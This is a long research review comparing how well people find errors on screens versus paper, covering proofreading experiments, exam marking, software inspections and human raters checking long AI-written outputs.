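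The second experiment lasted three times as long as the first, because readers in the first might have made up for a worse screen by trying harder for a short time. The third added a group with a dimmed screen. The fourth replaced the laptop with an iPad 2 that lay at the same angle as the paper. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation. For accuracy and speed, a negative value favours paper, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

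| Experiment | Readers on screen and on paper | Minutes of proofreading | Accuracy | Speed | Extra eyestrain on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laptop | 70 and 66 | 21 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.62* |
| 2. Laptop, long session | 79 and 79 | 63 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.29* |
| 3. Laptop | 62 and 65 | 42 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.39* |
| 3. Dimmed laptop | 59 and 65 | 42 | 0.18 | −0.26 | 0.52* |
| 4. Tablet at the angle of the paper | 69 and 62 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.42* | −0.04 |

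Accuracy did not differ significantly between screen and paper in any of the experiments, though average accuracy was slightly higher on screen. The only significant difference in speed favoured the tablet. Köpper used one-sided tests throughout, which make significance easier to reach, but the tablet's speed advantage would also be significant in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.02).

The accuracy score depends on speed as well as attention, because a faster reader comes across more errors in the three minutes allowed. It is therefore closer to the number of errors found per hour than to the share of errors found. According to the values Vitello read off the graphs, people covered about 500 to 525 words of each longer story, so they would have come across about 17 or 18 of the 30 errors. They scored about 11 or 12. On the laptop at normal brightness, both the score and the speed were about the same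 as on paper, so people can't have kept up their accuracy by slowing down. On the tablet, people read about 8% more words in the same time, which could account for their slightly higher score.

These readers knew their time was limited. In several comprehension studies, a known time limit widened the gap between screen and paper, but here there was no gap. One possible reason is that the proofreaders had less to plan, since they did not have to finish the story, decide which passages to reread or judge when they had learned enough. Looking for errors may also keep people more attentive than reading for a later test.

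The choice of texts may matter too. Most of the comprehension syntheses found little or no gap for narratives, and all of Köpper's texts were short stories. In *The effect of format on performance*, Eden and Eshet-Alkalai (2013) had 93 students edit 600-word informational texts on environmental awareness in print and digital form. The students did about equally well in both formats for every category of error, and they finished faster on screen. So the result is not confined to stories, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

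### How small a difference these experiments can rule out

With two separate groups, the number of people needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The number 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Köpper had about 68 people in each group, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.5. Detecting a difference of 0.2, roughly the size of the average gap in comprehension, would take about 390 people in each group. An experiment with 68 in each group would miss a difference that small more than three times out of four.

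Köpper assumed that any effect would be medium to large and planned for a difference of 0.6, which the experiments had a very good chance of detecting. But no single experiment provides much evidence about a small effect. Although the two groups in the second experiment scored almost exactly the same, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.31.

The four experiments used nearly the same task, so they are more informative together. Their average result, weighted by precision, is 0.11 in favour of the screen (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.28). This leaves out the dimmed screen, which was compared with the same paper group as the normal screen. Without the tablet, the average is 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.26). Both intervals exclude a disadvantage of 0.21 for the screen.

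The scores of a subgroup that proofread on both media had a standard deviation of roughly 3.5, so a disadvantage of 0.12 standard deviations would be about 0.4 of an error per story, compared with a typical score of about 12. If reading on a laptop makes young adults miss more misspellings and grammar errors on a single page, the effect is very small. The intervals apply only to this task, not to other kinds of error or longer documents.

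### Eyestrain and the preference for paper

In the first experiment, people rated their eyestrain at 16.6 after reading on the laptop and 12.1 after reading on paper, on a scale from 7 to 49. They also reported more fatigue after using the laptop, but that difference did not recur in the later experiments.

Many readers complained that the screen was too bright, but even when Köpper dimmed it to slightly below the brightness of the paper, eyestrain rose more than it did on paper. On the tablet, it rose no more than on paper. Köpper suggests that the surface of the eye dries out faster at an upright screen because people look straight ahead with their eyes wide open, whereas looking down at a page exposes less of the eye.

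Vitello calls this conclusion tenuous because no experiment put the same screen at different angles. The tablet was also smaller than the laptop and used a different type of panel. A simple, direct test would have one group use a tablet lying flat and another use the same tablet standing up.

Of the 134 people who gave a preference after trying both media in the first experiment, 108 preferred paper and 10 preferred the screen. Vitello suggests that such experiences may explain why many proofreaders distrust screens. If reading on screen feels worse, people may naturally assume they are also doing it worse. In these experiments, people reading on screen had more tired eyes but did not miss more errors, even after an hour. Köpper leaves open whether that would hold for many hours of reading in an office.

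Sharper screens seem to improve comfort but not accuracy. In two further experiments, Köpper compared displays with 132 and 264 dots per inch. The sharper display didn't affect comprehension or the speed and accuracy of proofreading, but people reported fewer headaches and less muscular discomfort when using it. This fits the idea that image quality stops limiting performance once a display is reasonably good.

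### Experiments that found fewer errors on screen

Other researchers did find that people catch fewer errors on screen. In an experiment by Wharton-Michael (2008), which Vitello reviews, students, mostly from journalism courses, had eight minutes to proofread newspaper articles of about 550 words. Each article contained 17 errors of spelling, grammar, punctuation, formatting or repetition. On average, the students found 9.8 errors (57%) on paper and 7.8 (46%) on screen.

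The students corrected the paper version with a pen and the screen version with Track Changes in Microsoft Word. Vitello points out that this difference may have contributed to the result. Tracking a change takes longer than striking out a letter, which leaves less of the eight minutes for reading. Professional proofreaders do work this way, however, so the comparison may be closer to practice than one in which readers call out errors. It shows the effect of switching from pen and paper to Word, but it can't separate the effect of reading on a screen from the effect of editing on one.

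The gap also depended on the article. For one about smoking, students found 10.5 errors on paper and 7.3 on screen. For one about the music service Napster, they found 9.0 and 8.3, not a significant difference. If slow marking were the whole explanation, both articles should have shown a similar gap, unless the errors in one were more awkward to correct in Word. Nobody has tested whether the effect of the topic would recur.

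The study by Hargis and colleagues (2017) is harder to assess. It examined how well younger and older people judge their own proofreading, and a follow-up experiment added a screen condition. Participants had three minutes to proofread texts of about 236 words with 16 misspellings and grammar errors. Participants found about nine errors in each text on paper and significantly fewer on screen. But according to Vitello, the article mentions the screen condition only briefly in its discussion and does not report how many errors people found on screen, what the display was or how they marked the errors.

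The people in that experiment did worse on screen but did not expect to. If the result is sound, they judged their own error detection less accurately on screen than on paper, a difference that almost no other proofreading experiment has measured. Köpper found the reverse, that people disliked the screen but performed just as well on it.

Matsuyama and Ikeuchi (2015) also found a disadvantage for the screen. In their Japanese technical report, *Effects of Different Display Media on Proofreading Effectiveness*, 24 people proofread more efficiently and more accurately on paper than on an LCD. To find out why, they then compared displays that reflect light, as paper does, with displays that shine light through the screen. The 20 people in this second experiment did not differ significantly between the two in errors found, wrong answers or reading time, although on average they found more errors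 with reflected light. Matsuyama and Ikeuchi conclude that they have not identified the cause.

### Touching the text

In the experiment most relevant to semantic errors, Shibata and colleagues (2015) gave 24 Japanese adults four single-page newspaper columns, two on paper and two on an iPad, and four minutes to find the five semantic errors in each. A typical error reversed the meaning by changing one word, such as "increased" to "decreased". Reading off a graph, Vitello put the share of errors found at about 60% on paper and 50% on the tablet. The gap amounts to one error out of the ten in each medium and was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02).

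People could hold the paper and the tablet however they liked, and they could write on both because a transparent film covered the tablet's screen. They wrote about equally often on the two but touched the text more on paper, either pointing at a word or sliding a finger or pen along a line. Shibata and colleagues suggest that pointing could help by directing attention to a word and by keeping a place in the text while the reader checks another passage against it. They suggest that sliding a finger along a line could help by slowing people down and stopping them from skipping words.

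A tablet discourages all this because it reacts to touch. One person put a hand on the screen during training, saw the text expand, and was careful about touching it from then on. Another did not want to touch the smooth glass.

People who touched the text more often also found more errors, with a correlation of 0.45, but the touching may not have helped them. Careful readers may be more likely both to follow the lines with a pen and to notice errors. People in their thirties also touched the text nearly three times as often as people in their twenties, so some other difference between the age groups could explain the correlation. The study had only 24 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72.

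Shibata and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with the same people, this time entirely on paper. In one condition participants could not touch the sheet, in another they could touch it but not write on it, and in a third they could do both. They found significantly fewer errors when they could not touch the sheet, but being allowed to write made no further difference.

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the experimenters controlled who could touch the text. However, the rule also stopped people from picking up the sheet or moving it closer. Some found this frustrating, and one compared it to looking at a bulletin board. Any of these effects may have reduced their accuracy. Even if touching helps on paper, a lack of touching may not have caused the gap between paper and tablet in the first experiment. To test that, someone could switch off the tablet's reactions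 to touch and see whether people then point at the text more and find more errors.

Vitello doubts that touching generally explains paper's advantage, because many experiments restricted it and their results show no clear pattern. Vitello cites Köpper's tablet experiment, where people read faster on the tablet although they could not freely touch either medium. But if paper's advantage comes from touching it, the advantage should disappear when people cannot touch the paper, so Köpper's results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it.

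### What the experiments add up to

The 26 experiments in Vitello's review come from 12 articles published between 1983 and 2017. Only four of the articles, containing seven of the experiments, appeared after 2000. Vitello repeated the literature search in 2022 and found nothing newer. The review leaves out the studies by Eden and Eshet-Alkalai and by Matsuyama and Ikeuchi.

The clearest pattern in the review is that almost all the early studies found slower reading on screen, while none of the studies after 2000 did. The evidence for this change is weaker than it seems, because neither Wharton-Michael nor Hargis and colleagues measured speed. In Shibata and colleagues' experiment, people took an average of 219 seconds on paper and 225 on the tablet, out of a maximum of 240. Most of them probably used nearly all the time they had, so any difference in speed would have been hard to detect.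 The conclusion therefore depends mostly on Köpper's four experiments, though the faster editing on screen in Eden and Eshet-Alkalai's study supports it.

Results for accuracy have been mixed in every decade. Vitello looked for moderators that might explain this, and 23 of the 26 experiments had tested at least one. Six found factors that changed the accuracy gap between screen and paper, including the topic of the text, the length of the session, the type of error, the way of marking errors and the quality of the display. None of these effects was consistent across studies. Many of the tests were also weak, because the experimenters varied a feature in only one medium or compared their results with those of an earlier experiment.

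Vitello finds no conclusive evidence that people proofread worse on screen in general, and concludes that the research does not support printing documents by default. The review reaches this view partly because more experiments found no significant difference in accuracy than found one. But most of the experiments were too small for that count to be a good guide. With 20 people in each of two separate groups, an experiment has only about a 10% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.21 standard deviations.

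Of the 25 experiments that measured accuracy, nine found at least one significant advantage for paper. The only significant advantage for a screen came from the IBM comparison with deliberately poor print. If the medium made no difference, about 2.5% of experiments would significantly favour paper by chance, or fewer than one of the 25. Some experiments made several comparisons, and journals may have been more willing to publish a difference than a null result, so the excess is smaller than it looks. Even so, nine results in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. Old equipment explains some of them, and marking methods may explain others.

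Of the seven experiments since 2000, four found no difference in accuracy between screen and paper, but all four are Köpper's. The other three, each by a different team, found an advantage for paper. Köpper's experiments deserve more weight because they had 611 readers in total and controlled the comparison much more tightly. But that control may also have removed whatever helped people on paper in other experiments, such as a pen or a sheet they could pick up. The most plausible interpretation is that people see errors equally well on a good screen, but proofread less well when the screen makes it harder to mark, point at or handle the text.

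### Short texts and surface errors

None of these recent experiments used a long document. Hargis and colleagues used texts of about 236 words, Wharton-Michael 550, Eden and Eshet-Alkalai 600 and Köpper at most about 880. Köpper's second experiment lasted more than an hour, but participants read 21 separate stories in that time. A long session like this tests whether people stay attentive, but not whether they notice contradictions between distant pages in one document.

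Most of the planted errors were also surface errors. Köpper included grammar errors to force people to read for meaning instead of scanning for odd-looking words, but readers can still detect a wrong verb ending from only a few neighbouring words.

The exceptions are few and small. One is a ten-person experiment by Gujar and colleagues that used rhyming words. They found no significant difference, even though one of their displays was an early LCD with 282 dots per inch, sharper than Köpper's laptop. According to Köpper, they acknowledged that the task may have been too short and simple to reveal a difference. Shibata and colleagues, who used errors that change the meaning of a passage, did find a gap.

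Two experiments are not enough to establish whether semantic errors are harder to find on screen, especially since the tablet's reactions to touch could explain the gap in one of them. Yet these errors matter most in practice. Vitello notes that the experiments did not let people use tools such as spelling checkers, which are available to anyone working on a computer. A spelling checker catches many of the misspellings that Köpper's readers were looking for, but it does not detect that a report says costs decreased when they actually rose.

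## Examiners and code inspectors working on screen

Most people in the proofreading experiments looked for misspellings in short texts. Exam markers and software inspectors look for other faults, such as a claim that the evidence doesn't support or two requirements that contradict each other. Both groups worked on paper for decades before moving to screens, and researchers compared the two media during the change. The marking studies used experienced examiners but compared only the marks they gave. The inspection experiments counted the errors found, but the inspectors were students.

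### Marks given on screen and on paper

Cambridge Assessment, a British exam organisation, ran two experiments with nearly the same design. In each, 12 examiners marked 90 essays on paper and 90 others on screen, as scanned images of the handwritten pages. Some examiners started on paper and others on screen, and each set of essays appeared in both media. Senior examiners had already marked every essay on paper to provide a reference mark.

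*An investigation into marker reliability and some qualitative aspects of on-screen essay marking* (Johnson and Nádas, 2009) used English literature essays from GCSE exams, which pupils in England usually take at 16. *Extended essay marking on screen* (Shiell, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment with longer history essays from A-level exams, usually taken at 18.

| | Literature essays | History essays |
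|---|---|---|
| Average length | 573 words | About 900 words |
| Maximum mark | 30 | 60 |
| Extra marks on screen, on average | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Annotations per essay, using types available in both media | 19.5 on paper, 18.6 on screen | 20.1 on paper, 5.9 on screen |
| Main sources of extra workload on screen | Frustration | Physical demand and fatigue |

On average, the history examiners' marks differed from the reference mark by 5.8 marks on paper and 5.7 on screen. The published figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.35 marks on this difference. That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the result is much more precise than those of the proofreading experiments. However, it applies to these 12 examiners, and others might respond differently to the screen.

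The extra 0.44 marks that history essays received on screen were statistically significant but amounted to less than 1% of the scale. Differences between examiners accounted for about 100 times as much of the variation in marks as the medium did. In the literature experiment, 11 of the 12 examiners marked equally severely in both media. The other examiner's marks were closer to the reference marks when marking on screen than on paper.

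In Hong Kong, Coniam (2009), in *A comparison of onscreen and paper-based marking*, had 30 raters re-mark on paper 100 English exam scripts that they had marked on screen nine months earlier. According to the review *網上評卷的實踐與思考* ("The practice of on-screen marking and reflections on it"), the Hong Kong validation studies found that scores given on screen and on paper were statistically comparable.

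In Coniam's study, the screen marking counted towards real exam results and always came first, while the paper marking had no consequences. If raters took more care in the live exam, that could have hidden a disadvantage of marking on screen. *The Comparability of Marking on Screen and on Paper* (Coniam, 2011) used the same order with 14 markers of Liberal Studies, a school subject about current issues.

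Johnson and Nádas cite one less favourable result, from a 2008 study by Fowles. When examiners re-marked essays, the correlation between the two sets of marks was significantly lower if the re-marking was on screen. But Shiell and colleagues list the same study among four that found that the medium had a negligible effect on accuracy. Both descriptions could be right. If some essays gain two marks on screen and as many lose two, the average stays the same while the correlation falls.

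### What a mark reveals about the errors an examiner noticed

An essay mark combines many good and bad impressions. Overlooking an error raises the mark and overlooking a good point lowers it, so an examiner who misses more of both on screen could still give the same average mark as on paper.

Even without offsetting effects, a large drop in error detection may barely change the mark. Suppose an essay contains ten factual errors and the examiner deducts half a mark for each one noticed. An examiner who notices seven on paper and six on screen gives half a mark more on screen, about the same as the difference Shiell and colleagues found. Their result is therefore compatible with a detection rate ten percentage points lower on screen. It does not show that examiners missed more errors, because they may have been more lenient for other reasons, such as being able to enlarge poor handwriting.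 Examiners also judge a history essay as a whole rather than simply deducting marks for each error.

The distance from the reference mark avoids some of the cancelling, because a mark that is too high and one that is too low both count as inaccurate. However, examiners already disagree so much that extra lapses are hard to see. On paper, the differences between the history examiners' marks and the reference marks had a standard deviation of about 7.6. Suppose that lapses on screen added a random error with a standard deviation of two marks. The total would rise only to

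√(7.6² + 2²) ≈ 7.9

and the average distance from the reference mark would rise from about 5.8 to 6.0. An increase of that size is within the margin of error.

The reference marks are themselves judgments, set by one senior examiner for the history essays and agreed by two for the literature essays. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (2026), from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, acknowledges that students could get different results from a different marker. A mark close to the reference shows agreement with a senior colleague, who may have overlooked the same errors.

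Neither Cambridge experiment counted the faults that examiners noticed. Their closest measure was whether examiners responded to the same qualities on screen and on paper. In the literature experiment, the two senior examiners listed 21 features that distinguished better essays from worse ones, such as "insight into characters' motivation and interaction", and rated 106 essays on each. Johnson and Nádas found that no feature affected the accuracy of marking differently in the two media, and Shiell and colleagues found the same with features of the history essays.

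This is evidence against a large effect. If examiners often missed poorly developed arguments when reading on screen, we would expect them to have marked weak essays too generously. But qualities like insight run through a whole essay, so examiners can judge them correctly even if they miss a wrong date.

Counting annotations is no substitute for counting the errors examiners notice. On the history essays, examiners made an average of 35 annotations on paper and 6 on screen, partly because the software offered only 17 types. They also made less use on screen of the types available in both media, but nearly all of that difference came from underlining, lines in the margin and ticks. Without these three, the average was 4.4 in both media. A tick usually marks something good, and an examiner can notice an error without underlining it.

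### How examiners worked on screen

Although the marks were similar, in both experiments the examiners whom the researchers observed read in a more linear way on screen and turned back less often. One history examiner said that turning a page was physically easier than scrolling back. Examiners also said they were less likely to return to essays they had already marked, which many normally did to keep their standards consistent.

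The researchers watched four of the history examiners closely. These four pointed at words and followed lines with a finger, pencil or mouse less often on screen than on paper. The Japanese proofreaders also did this less often on a tablet. The examiners were as likely on screen as on paper to keep a place in one text while looking at another. Four people are too few to establish a general pattern, especially because their habits varied a lot.

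Johnson and Nádas also asked five examiners to recall where in an essay they had made their first two annotations. All five remembered the page of at least one annotation when they had read on paper, but only two did when they had read on screen. One examiner said that zooming and scrolling made it harder to remember where something had been. Fixed pages may help people remember where a passage is, which would explain the difference, but five people are again too few for a firm conclusion.

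In both experiments, examiners reported on a standard questionnaire that their workload was higher on screen. Those who marked literature essays mainly reported more frustration, which eased as they got used to the software. Those who marked history essays mainly reported physical demand and fatigue, and most often blamed their tiredness on looking at the screen. Köpper's proofreaders also reported that their eyes were more tired after using a laptop, but they did not miss more errors.

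Johnson and Nádas suggest that examiners had enough spare mental capacity to absorb the extra effort. If so, accuracy should eventually fall as the task gets harder. Shiell and colleagues chose longer essays to test this, and accuracy did not fall. But 900 words is still short, about the length of Köpper's stories, and the examiners had plenty of time. Turning back and remembering where things are in the text may also matter little for giving an overall mark, though they would matter more for finding a contradiction between two distant passages.

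### Defects in code and requirements

In a software inspection, people read code, or documents written before the code, to find defects. Inspection experiments measure error detection more directly than exam marks do, because researchers count the true defects people find.

Macdonald and Miller (1998), in *A Comparison of Tool-Based and Paper-Based Software Inspection*, had 43 students inspect two C++ programs of about 150 lines each, using either paper or a software tool called ASSIST. The students first worked alone and then met in groups to combine their findings. They found about as many defects and raised about as many false alarms with the tool as on paper, so there is no sign that they kept up their detection rate on screen by reporting more doubtful cases.

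But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest disadvantage. If students' scores on screen and paper correlated at 0.5, a comparison of 43 people would miss a true difference of 0.21 standard deviations about seven times out of ten. The programs were also short, roughly three printed pages each.

Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, a group in Austria, used a much longer document in *An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings*. It was a 47-page requirements specification, which sets out what a planned program must do. It had about 13,000 words, 16 diagrams and 97 planted defects, or about one defect every 134 words. The longest texts in the experiments Vitello reviewed had little more than a tenth as many words.

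Students inspected versions of this document on paper in two experiments between 1999 and 2001, and with a software tool in a third in 2002. In *An Experiment Family to Investigate the Defect Detection Effect of Tool-Support* (2003), the same three researchers compared how well people did working alone. The detection rate was similar with the tool and on paper, and people using the tool spent significantly less time. With the tool, fewer defects were found by more than one person.

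This is the best evidence so far that people can find errors in a long document as well on screen as on paper. Inspectors also spent far longer on the task than most proofreaders do in experiments. In Halling, Grünbacher and Biffl's *Groupware Support for Software Requirements Inspection*, individuals spent two to eight hours looking for defects on paper.

The comparison has serious weaknesses, however. Different students took part in different years, so they were not randomly assigned to paper or screen. Besides displaying the document, the tool guided people through the inspection and recorded the defects they reported, which could have saved time or made up for a disadvantage of reading on screen.

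Grünbacher and colleagues have no detailed figures for false alarms in inspections on paper, so it is unclear whether people using the tool were as good as those working on paper at telling defects from sound text. People using the tool certainly reported many false alarms. When the seven groups met to review their findings, they discarded an average of 15.5% of the false alarms and 10.8% of all reports. If every report was either a true defect or a false alarm, the figures for the individual groups imply that about 60% of the reports were false alarms before the meetings.

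The group meetings also seemed to go better with the tool. Groups using it wrongly discarded 2.7% of the true defects, compared with 32.2% for groups working on paper. But the paper groups also had to search for new defects during the meeting, so the difference may have little to do with the medium.

Few other researchers have compared the two media directly. Halling and colleagues wrote that developers had not tested most inspection tools against paper in the same setting. Where there was evidence, the tools were no less effective than paper, which they called "a rather unsatisfactory result" because they had hoped for an improvement. In *A family of experiments to investigate the effects of groupware* (2006), they still found little such research.

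More recently, El-Attar (2022), in *Are models better read on paper or on screen?*, asked 74 software engineering students questions about software diagrams that they saw both on paper and on screen. They answered faster on screen, and there was some evidence that they also made fewer mistakes. The experiment tested comprehension, not the ability to find defects. El-Attar also warns that people process diagrams and text differently, so the result may not apply to written documents.

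### Experience, familiar tools and real stakes

The history examiners had 6 to 31 years of marking experience, averaging almost 17. Their results make it less likely that reading on screen greatly impairs professionals' overall judgment. But they had practised giving marks, and someone who is good at placing an essay on a 60-mark scale may not be especially good at finding every error in it.

Only five of the 12 Cambridge examiners had marked essays on screen before, and Shiell and colleagues expect the extra workload to shrink with practice. Today's examiners have more experience of marking on screen. Coniam and Yan, in *A comparative picture of the ease of use and acceptance*, report that Hong Kong has marked most of its public exams this way since 2012. If unfamiliar software held the Cambridge examiners back, people who mark on screen every year might do better on screen than the Cambridge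 group did.

In both Cambridge experiments, the marks did not affect any candidate, and examiners had more time and fewer essays than in a normal exam season. The reduced time pressure may have helped them on screen, since time limits widened the comprehension gap between screen and paper in several experiments with students. Coniam's raters marked under real exam conditions, but only on screen.

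None of these studies tested experienced professionals searching for known errors both on screen and on paper under their usual deadlines. An exam board could do this by adding factual errors and contradictions to essays and asking examiners to report every one they find. Counting correct reports and false alarms separately would show whether examiners who give the same marks on screen as on paper also notice the same errors.

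## People rating long model outputs on screen

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which raters check the same long AI output on paper and on screen, or by scrolling and by paging. Any estimate of how the medium affects raters must therefore be inferred from studies of other readers and other texts.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which compared two layouts on a screen. Ten professional translators marked errors in machine translations from English into Korean, seeing some segments (a sentence or a paragraph) in isolation and others within the full document. They marked almost the same number of errors per segment, 2.36 in isolation and 2.31 in the document, and worked faster with the document in view (61 seconds per segment instead of 76). There was no key to the true errors, so the similar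 counts do not prove that the translators detected errors equally well in both layouts.

In a third condition, each document combined segments from different translation systems, so that terms, names and the level of formality could change from one segment to the next. The translators still marked only 2.37 errors per segment, although the inconsistency was easy to notice. When three raters chose which of two passages read like the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent one in 87.3% of trials. Kim and colleagues attribute the low error count to the rating form, which covers each segment separately and has no place for a judgment of the whole document. A rater who notices that page 9 contradicts page 2 may also have nowhere to record it, whether reading on screen or on paper.

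### Rating interfaces

Many raters of Google's models work against a timer. For a Guardian investigation, reprinted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One said she was given a prompt with two responses, chose the one that fitted the guidelines better and rated it for violations. She also had to judge whether the responses were true and cited accurate sources. Another rater's time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

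If a task has two such responses, reading both once at 200 words a minute takes five minutes. That leaves ten minutes to check the claims and record a judgment. Raters also got questions outside their expertise. One had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

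Other raters also say they have too little time. In a survey of data workers by the US trade union CWA, more than half of those given an estimated time for their tasks felt it was often too short for accurate work. Some academic studies also set short limits. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), raters had three minutes to compare a model-written abstract with the original, and eight minutes to read sections of an article and a model's critique of it before scoring the critique from 1 to 5.

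Raters of longer reports often judge the whole text at once. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a website that shows two reports side by side, each written by an AI agent that searches the web. Raters choose one report, declare a tie or reject both. They can also highlight a passage and vote it up or down. In a trial, 17 students and industry researchers compared reports on 176 questions and highlighted 593 passages, fewer than two per report, so most of a report got no specific feedback.

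In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level annotators scored 72 research reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality, with no separate score for accuracy. An annotator who found a false claim could only lower one of these scores, which would not show what the annotator had found.

Instructions can also limit error detection. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) instructed raters to read two responses carefully and highlight what they liked in green and what they disliked in red, but only to "briefly skim" the source document for the responses. Raters who follow these instructions will probably miss many claims that contradict the source, whether they read on paper or on screen.

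It is hard to know how typical these arrangements are. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated longer model-written texts. Only about half included guidelines for the raters, and 29% gave information about payment. The most common tasks were yes-or-no judgments (26%) and choices between two outputs (22%). Among papers that reported the number of raters, the median was three.

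### Predictions for each condition

The comprehension studies and the error-detection studies often predict different things for the conditions in which raters work.

| Condition | Evidence on comprehension | Evidence on finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Informational text | Larger disadvantage for screens than with stories, at least on computers | No clear difference when students edited informational texts |
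| Scrolling | Probably a larger disadvantage for screens | Fewer global corrections than with paging, in one experiment from 1997 |
| A known time limit | Larger disadvantage for students at desktop computers | No disadvantage in Köpper's timed experiments |
| Marking with a mouse or keyboard | Did not explain the gap in one experiment | Fewer errors found in Word than with a pen, in one experiment |
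| Long sessions | Little evidence | Conflicting results on old screens, no disadvantage after an hour on a laptop |
| Errors of meaning | Gap no larger for questions that require an inference | Fewer errors found on a tablet than on paper, in one experiment with 24 people |

The comprehension studies suggest that rating is close to a worst case for reading on screens, since raters read informational text under time pressure and often have to scroll. The error-detection studies are less concerning, but they mostly used short texts with misspellings. Vitello also notes that most of them measured how fast people read, not how fast they found errors. They are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a rater will find in a limited time.

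The effect of scrolling depends on the length of the output. A 500-word response may nearly fit on one large screen, but a research report can fill many. The only error-detection experiments with a document as long as a research report are the Austrian software inspections, which showed no clear disadvantage for the screen but did not randomly assign students to screen or paper.

Neither body of research covers two texts shown side by side. Each text gets half the window, so the lines are shorter and the rater has to scroll more. But having two answers to the same question, on screen or on paper, can make errors easier to find. If one gives a threshold of 170 and the other 175, the rater knows that at least one is wrong and where to look.

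### How many errors raters find

The most informative measurement comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which PhD students checked claims in long AI-written research reports. Each student had published in the field and written the question the report answered. The students worked on screen, with the report split into sentences on the left and fields for a verdict and a short justification on the right. They could jump from any claim to its place in the report. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and full payment depended on passing a hidden test.

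To test the experts, Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others. These test claims made up a quarter of the total. Most were sentences from the reports, altered to introduce an error, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The experts judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%).

The test also included sound claims, so this figure is not a detection rate. If the 120 altered claims were the only false ones, 23 were sound. The detection rate was then between 53% (64 of 120 errors), if the experts judged all 23 sound claims correctly, and 73% (87 of 120), if they judged none of them correctly. This assumes that any verdict other than "supported" counted as catching the error.

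All the experts read on screen, so the result doesn't show how they would have done on paper. The display is unlikely to explain most of the missed errors, though, because checking one difficult claim against the scientific literature can take hours. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues also found that attention declined over long sessions, and that specialists in one area of language-model research worked more slowly and made more errors when they checked reports on a neighbouring area. They give no figures for these effects, but the pilot suggests that session length and expertise matter a good deal even when the display stays the same.

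For some claims, it isn't clear what counts as an error. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded claims by an AI agent that measures quantum devices and disagreed on 51 of 145 items. Reading on paper instead of on screen would not settle a disagreement about what the evidence supports.

Persuasive writing can also mislead raters, and printing would not solve this problem because the tone is the same on paper. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier work in which an assertive tone changed how many factual errors people thought a response contained. The paper also compared people with AI annotators that could use checking tools. On long factual answers, the AI annotators agreed with the reference labels more often than the people did, and the paper suggests time limits and fatigue as possible reasons.

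Knowing that a text comes from an AI may not make readers more careful. In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) told one group of readers that a person had written a passage, told another that an AI had, and didn't tell a third group who wrote it. The groups did not differ significantly in how many inconsistencies they found. In exploratory analyses, working memory and reading comprehension predicted error detection, which fits the scrolling experiments with long texts.

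Flores Cruz also varied how fast the words appeared on screen. People found more inconsistencies at 100 words a minute than at 600, but they were also more willing to report one. Their ability to tell inconsistent passages from consistent ones did not differ significantly between the two speeds. So a change in the display can raise the detection rate without making people better at judging the text.

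Detection also depends on the kind of error. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people audited five AI-written papers by hand and found that the numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors were claims broader than the study supported. One abstract began with a statement about "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one, logistic regression. To notice this, readers have to remember or look up what the study tested, possibly many pages away, so scrolling may affect whether they catch such errors.

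### Search, source links and automatic flags

A rater who prints an output loses the search function and the links to its sources, so they have to go back to the screen to check a citation. Highlighted passages and written comments can be printed, but the rater can't click on them.

Some interfaces also show raters the sources. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), raters checked one sentence at a time, with the cited sources on the right and the relevant quotations highlighted. This removes most of the scrolling and the need to remember where a source passage was. But a rater who checks a report one sentence at a time may be less likely to notice that two distant sentences contradict each other.

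Highlighting can help people find small errors that change the meaning. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) tested this on translations by marking phrases that differed in meaning between the original and the translation. People who saw the highlights found more of the critical errors, though the improvement for negation errors was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Without highlights, people often missed these errors, as Shafto's readers did with errors of meaning on paper.

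Huang and colleagues tested a more powerful aid. After judging the claims alone, the experts saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons and could revise their own verdicts. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to about 80% after the first agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and to 90.9% after two stronger ones. The gain is much larger than any difference between screen and paper in the modern proofreading experiments, although the studies used different measures.

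The published percentages for the first agent correspond to these numbers of test claims:

| Before seeing the agent's verdict | Claims | Expert right afterwards | Expert wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 | 4 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 | 16 |

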